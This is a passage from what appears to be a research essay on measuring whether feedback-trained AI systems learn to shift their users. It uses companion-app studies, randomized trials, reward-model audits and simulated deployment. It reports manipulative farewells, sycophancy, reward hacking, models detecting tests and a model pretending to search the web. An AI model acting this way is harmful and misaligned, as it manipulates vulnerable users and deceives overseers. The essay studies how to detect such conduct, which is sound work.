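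Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. Some used guilt, some hinted at a secret or a reward, and some described physically holding the user back. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people, who chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When the chatbot answered that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. With the other four tactics, they stayed 42 to 63 seconds.

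In a second experiment, hinting at something unsaid raised people's curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not increase their enjoyment. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. These experiments are good evidence that a single reply can change a user's state of mind and behaviour, at least briefly.

The experiments can't show that a model learned this behaviour from reward, because the researchers scripted the farewells. In the apps, the same words could come from a character's written instructions, from fiction in which lovers cling to each other when they part, or from training on engagement. For three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so users' preference for clingy characters may also have raised the rate of these farewells. Flourish produced none, which fits any of these explanations, since a wellbeing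 company would probably choose different characters, examples and rewards. De Freitas and colleagues leave the origin of the behaviour to future research.

Chai provides slight evidence against reward as the main cause. It had described choosing replies based on whether users kept writing, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. Its system may have changed since 2023, and its characters differ from those on other apps. A proper test would run the same characters, with the same instructions, on a model before and after training on engagement.

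### Separating learned influence from learned tailoring

Three kinds of observation would separate the two, and with real people only one exists, in part.

One experiment that has been only partly done would randomly assign people to talk with an assistant from before reward training, an assistant from after it, or nobody, and compare how much their beliefs change. If training taught only tailoring, the later assistant would agree with people more but wouldn't necessarily change their beliefs more. Wen and colleagues came closest to this experiment, but they studied paid evaluators reading single outputs and had no group that read nothing.

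Another test would change who gives the ratings. A developer could train one copy of an assistant on users' ratings at the end of a conversation, and another on ratings of the same final replies by people who had the same initial opinions but hadn't taken part. Both groups should reward agreement with those opinions, but only the users would reward an assistant for having soothed the café owner several messages earlier. Testing the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about people who rate answers to their own prompts wouldn't be enough to separate these effects, because those people may already hold the opinion in the prompt.

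The remaining test would compare training with and without credit for later ratings. Influence that raises ratings only later should depend on that credit, while tailoring that pleases the user immediately should appear either way. Krueger and colleagues made such a comparison with very small learners, but nobody else appears to have published one, and none exists for an assistant trained on real users.

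## How to detect whether a deployed assistant has learned to shift its users

A developer could find out whether training taught an assistant to influence people by giving one random group of users the trained version and another group an earlier *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved before that training. Call the earlier checkpoint $\pi_0$ and the trained version $\pi_1$, and let $\theta$ be a user's belief, mood or preference, measured on some scale after a period of use. The *learned influence* is the average difference between the groups:

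$$L=\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid\pi_1]-\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid\pi_0].$$

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. The two versions should differ only in whether training rewarded user feedback, because otherwise $L$ includes the effects of new data or instructions.

The developer also needs to know whether the change raises the reward. One way to find out is to show both groups the same reply $y$ and compare their ratings:

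$$G=\mathbb{E}[R_\theta(y)\mid\pi_1]-\mathbb{E}[R_\theta(y)\mid\pi_0].$$

Tailoring can't explain a difference in ratings here, because everyone rates the same reply. For people like the café owner, $L$ could be the change in how much they want figures on passing trade, and $G$ could be the extra approval they then give to the same cheerful paragraph about names.

If users have changed but $G$ isn't positive, the change is probably a by-product of training. In a forum comment on recommender systems, Carroll (posting as micahcarroll) similarly separates accidental side effects from influence that a system has an incentive to produce. If $G$ is positive, the assistant could have learned the influence from reward, provided that training credited it for the later ratings. Neither number measures whether the change was bad for users.

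An average can also hide influence. If an assistant hardens everyone's political opinions, users on the left move left, users on the right move right, and $L$ may be close to zero. Akbulut and colleagues avoided this in their manipulation studies by separating people according to their initial views. They measured whether beliefs grew stronger among people who began neutral or agreed with the model's position, and whether people who began opposed to it changed sides.

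### Why a before-and-after difference is not enough

People who use an assistant can change for many reasons other than the assistant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized less. The researchers point out that every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

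Surveys can also show changes that the assistant didn't cause. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports that people's stated beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points when they talked with GPT-4o, counting movement in either direction. Someone without a firm opinion might answer 40 one minute and 55 the next, so part of that figure would probably appear after any conversation.

Including a comparison group with no chatbot solves this problem, but it measures only what a chatbot does to people, not whether training on feedback taught it to do so. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that six weeks with a wellbeing-oriented companion app improved students' wellbeing compared with students who didn't get the app. In another study it describes, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person did.

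### Randomized trials of different versions

In a trial of checkpoints, researchers survey people, randomly assign each person to a version of the assistant, let them use it for some weeks, and survey them again. No one appears to have run such a trial of training on user feedback, but researchers have run trials with versions they deliberately made different.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to create five versions of Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how much they sought a personal relationship. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the two relationship-seeking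 versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All rows except the last use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
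| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |

The conversations therefore changed what people believed and wanted, but had no detectable effect on their emotional health. The relationship-seeking versions' advantage in ratings shrank by 62%, so if growing attachment made people easier to please, the effect was too small to make up for the fading novelty. The trial provides more support for the worry about return visits, because people who want more AI companionship may come back more often. It couldn't test this directly because the conversations were scheduled.

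*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 American adults discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or with no AI. Users of both the sycophantic and the neutral version felt increasingly understood by the AI, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated how much of that change sycophancy caused. The sycophantic group was less satisfied with real social interactions than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

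The researchers chose topics where validation could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, and used instructions to make the versions clearly different. A single round of training on feedback would probably produce a smaller difference.

### How many users a trial needs

With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection as before, the number of users needed for each version is about

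$$n\approx\frac{2\times7.84}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the average shift in standard deviations.

| Shift to detect | Average over the users tested | Users per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in everyone | 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.05 in everyone | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.5 in 2% of users, who can't be identified | 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 0.5 in the same 2%, tested separately | 0.5 | 63 |

The three-week trial had about 340 people per group, which by this formula is enough to detect a shift of about 0.21. It would probably have missed a shift a quarter of that size.

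Surveying people beforehand makes a trial more sensitive, because researchers can subtract much of the variation between people that existed before it began. If Kirk and colleagues divided people evenly among the versions, each side of their comparison had about 800 people. A simple comparison of final scores would then have a margin of error of about 0.10, but theirs was 0.05. Halving the margin by recruiting more people would take four times as many participants.

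Identifying susceptible users reduces the number of people needed even further. Finding 126 of them, 63 for each version, means screening about 6,300 people, compared with 314,000 participants for a trial without screening. The screening has to happen before the trial, because researchers who searched the results for people who had changed a lot would find some by chance with any version. A poor screen loses much of the benefit. If only one in five of the selected users is susceptible, the average shift falls to 0.1 and the trial needs about 1,600 people per version.

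The most informative trial would therefore give vulnerable people a version of the assistant that researchers suspect would harm them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) argues that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and agree to take part. People who volunteer may be less susceptible than those who don't, which would make the sample less representative, but informed consent is a good reason to accept that.

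### Users who stay and users who leave

When people drop out of a trial, the results can differ between versions of the assistant even if neither version changed anyone. Only 981 of the 2,539 people OpenAI and MIT recruited (39%) completed their trial, compared with 89% in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Suppose one user in ten is unhappy and scores one standard deviation below the others. If half of the unhappy users leave one version and none leave the other, the average scores of the remaining users will differ by about 0.05 standard deviations. That is as large as the effect that takes 6,300 users per version to detect. To avoid this bias, researchers should try to survey everyone they assigned to either version, including people who stopped using the assistant.

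People also choose how much to use an assistant. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, those who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. This doesn't establish that usage made them lonely, because lonely people may talk to it more. The same problem applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice and linked sustained use to lower wellbeing.

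Comparing people with equal usage can hide an assistant's effect, because the version people receive can change how much they use it. In a trial by Fang and colleagues, participants with an engaging voice assistant used it for 6.2 minutes a day, while those with text used it for 4.4. When the researchers controlled for usage, the voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group. But if an assistant makes people lonelier by keeping them talking, controlling for usage removes that effect. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes the trial as finding no significant effect of the versions people received.

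### The same message from different users

A cheaper method needs no human participants. Researchers write a message, attach different descriptions of the user and compare the replies. Running the same set on both checkpoints shows whether training changed the assistant's response to a trait. If $q_\pi$ is the share of replies with some behaviour, such as soothing instead of answering, the learned part is

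$$\big[q_{\pi_1}(\text{trait})-q_{\pi_1}(\text{no trait})\big]-\big[q_{\pi_0}(\text{trait})-q_{\pi_0}(\text{no trait})\big].$$

Detecting whether an assistant has learned to shift its users requires controls like those in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, where a user's profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The researchers also tested somebody else's profile and a long technical conversation without a profile, which lowered agreement by 1.5 points. When they put such a conversation between the profile and the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points, so a test with short prompts may overstate the effect in long conversations. They also checked their automatic grader, which matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 replies.

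The researchers compared released models, not earlier checkpoints, but in a separate experiment they followed a small model through training. A language model supplied the reward, using grading rules that favoured either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. The researchers did this for 20 values and gave every resulting model the same test messages. The models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately more often, by an average of 0.3 points after 10 training steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

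Because each pair of runs differed only in its grading rules, this is good evidence that reward caused the difference. It also shows that testing with identical prompts can detect a small effect as it develops. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, and with 20 random values the effect went in both directions.

Changing a single detail of a user's profile is a more precise test. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), reversing the preference stored in a user's profile reversed 94.8% of the responses. But researchers have to guess which details matter. In the therapy simulations, a model learned to identify gameable users by their liking for red objects, a detail few testers would think to vary. The method measures only what the assistant writes, so it can show that the assistant tailors its responses to vulnerable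 people, but not whether those responses change them.

### Reading conversation logs automatically

Developers already have records of how users change over months. To study them without having people read private conversations, a developer can have a language model answer fixed questions about each one, such as whether the user seeks emotional support, and keep only the answers. Phang and colleagues made about 36 million such classifications across more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and linked the results to internal user identifiers to follow people over time.

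The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never showed most of the emotional signs. The 10% who showed a given sign most often showed it regularly, in some cases in more than half of their conversations. Most users changed little over time, but small groups came to show more or fewer signs. The researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant or events in users' lives had caused these changes.

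Random assignment would solve that problem. In a live test, developers could run the same classifiers on both groups and compare how users' own messages change. Counting the assistant's messages would be misleading, because a warmer version uses more affectionate language whether or not its users feel any different. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the engaging voice assistant showed more emotional signs than the neutral one, but its users didn't consistently show more than the neutral assistant's users.

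Classifier errors then matter. Suppose 1% of users of the earlier version show signs of dependence, compared with 1.2% for the new version. A perfect classifier would need about 43,000 users per version to detect the difference. One that finds 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users would need about 115,000. If the new version also led users to write in a style that raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.2%, the measured difference would be about as large even if dependence hadn't changed. A developer should therefore have people check samples from both versions, with the users' consent, or survey some of the same users.

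### What the reward model pays for

Inspecting the reward model can reveal an incentive before the assistant has learned to pursue it. Researchers usually change one feature of a reply and see how the score changes. They can also search for features they hadn't thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) took 50 pairs of responses scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model, generated possible explanations for the scores and tested them by editing the responses. It identified six features that a policy might exploit.

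Small tests can be misleading. *reward-lens* (2026) found that two public reward models strongly penalized sycophancy, but it used only two pairs of replies. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models scored agreement higher than correction on about a third of their prompts. Such a model would still favour correction on both of two randomly chosen prompts more than 40% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human choices that developers use to train reward models, and measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Much of this was harmless, because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot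 Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. An audit that reported only the average would miss the conversations where agreement does the most damage.

These tests all concern tailoring. To check whether training rewards influence, a developer could keep the final reply fixed and edit the earlier conversation, so that in one copy the café owner still wants her figures and in the other she has stopped worrying. If the reward model scores the same paragraph about names higher in the second copy, then training on whole conversations could reward the assistant for calming her. Meta's team found a pattern of this kind when its reward model gave too much weight to users' earlier satisfaction. The edited conversations would have to be realistic, because otherwise the score might reflect a change in writing style.

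Correcting a known fault in a reward model doesn't guarantee that policies will stop exploiting the model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, researchers added about 15,000 examples of exploited behaviour to the 30,000 examples they had used to train a reward model. A policy trained against the resulting model also exploited it, mostly in different ways.

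### Assistants that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when its prompt looks like a test. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Anyone checking whether an assistant influences its users therefore needs test conversations that look like ordinary use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use real conversations. They take a past ChatGPT conversation with identifying details removed, cut it off after a user's message and have a new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then count various kinds of misbehaviour. The OpenAI team, which includes researchers who worked on the therapy simulations, analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

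When the team asked a model whether each conversation was a test, it answered yes for at least 98.9% of the traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In the same forum comments, Carroll suggests that asking directly probably inflates such figures. The models' reasoning showed signs of suspecting an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% in one group of traditional tests, though a model might suspect a test without writing so.

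The simulations also predicted behaviour after release reasonably well. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Some forecasts were far off, though. For example, GPT-5.4 used the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, and it did this 21 times as often as predicted.

This method works well for finding a tactic in an assistant's replies. In the earlier example with a KL penalty of 0.05, training raised soothing from 1% to 1.5% of replies. Detecting that rise would take about 7,700 real conversations per checkpoint, a small number for a developer. But the simulation stops after one reply, so it can't measure how the reply affects the user.

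### What outsiders can do

Outside researchers can survey users of released assistants and send the assistants identical prompts, but they usually can't access earlier checkpoints, private logs or reward models. They can compare one release with the next, but successive releases differ in much more than feedback training.

Public conversations can partly replace private logs, well enough to suggest where to look for misbehaviour but not to measure a small change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues repeated their simulations with WildChat, a set of public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The estimated rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat simulations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

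Missing checkpoints are harder to replace. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions would make the final version of Tülu 3 back down most under pressure. Their list was 90% correct when they based it on the model's own previous training stage, but 50% correct when they based it on a related model from the same starting point. An outsider who tests a similar open model could therefore look for influence on the wrong subjects. Developers could help by letting independent researchers test both checkpoints without releasing them publicly.

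### What a null result would rule out

A trial that finds no difference rules out only effects larger than its margin of error, and only for the outcomes, users and period it covered. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the interval for emotional health excluded average harm of more than 0.05 standard deviations, but one user in ten could still have been harmed by half a standard deviation.

Severe cases are harder to exclude. If researchers follow 6,000 users and none has a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,000. Among the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, that would be 400,000 people.

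A short trial can miss an effect too. After a single conversation, relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on whether people believed that AI is conscious, but after a month the difference was nearly five points. The choice of checkpoint can also lead to a missed effect. If the earlier version had already learned to influence users from thumbs-up data, the two groups could change equally and $L$ would be zero.

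Even a precise null result for users' beliefs wouldn't rule out other effects, such as a change in mood. A null result for $G$ would be more useful for judging the incentive, because it limits how much influence could raise the reward. But ruling out a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the approval rate takes about 2.5 million ratings per version when 80% are normally positive. Training needs a similar number of relevant ratings to pick up an effect of that size reliably. A trial with a few thousand people therefore can't rule out a small gain that training on many millions of ratings might still teach an assistant to pursue.
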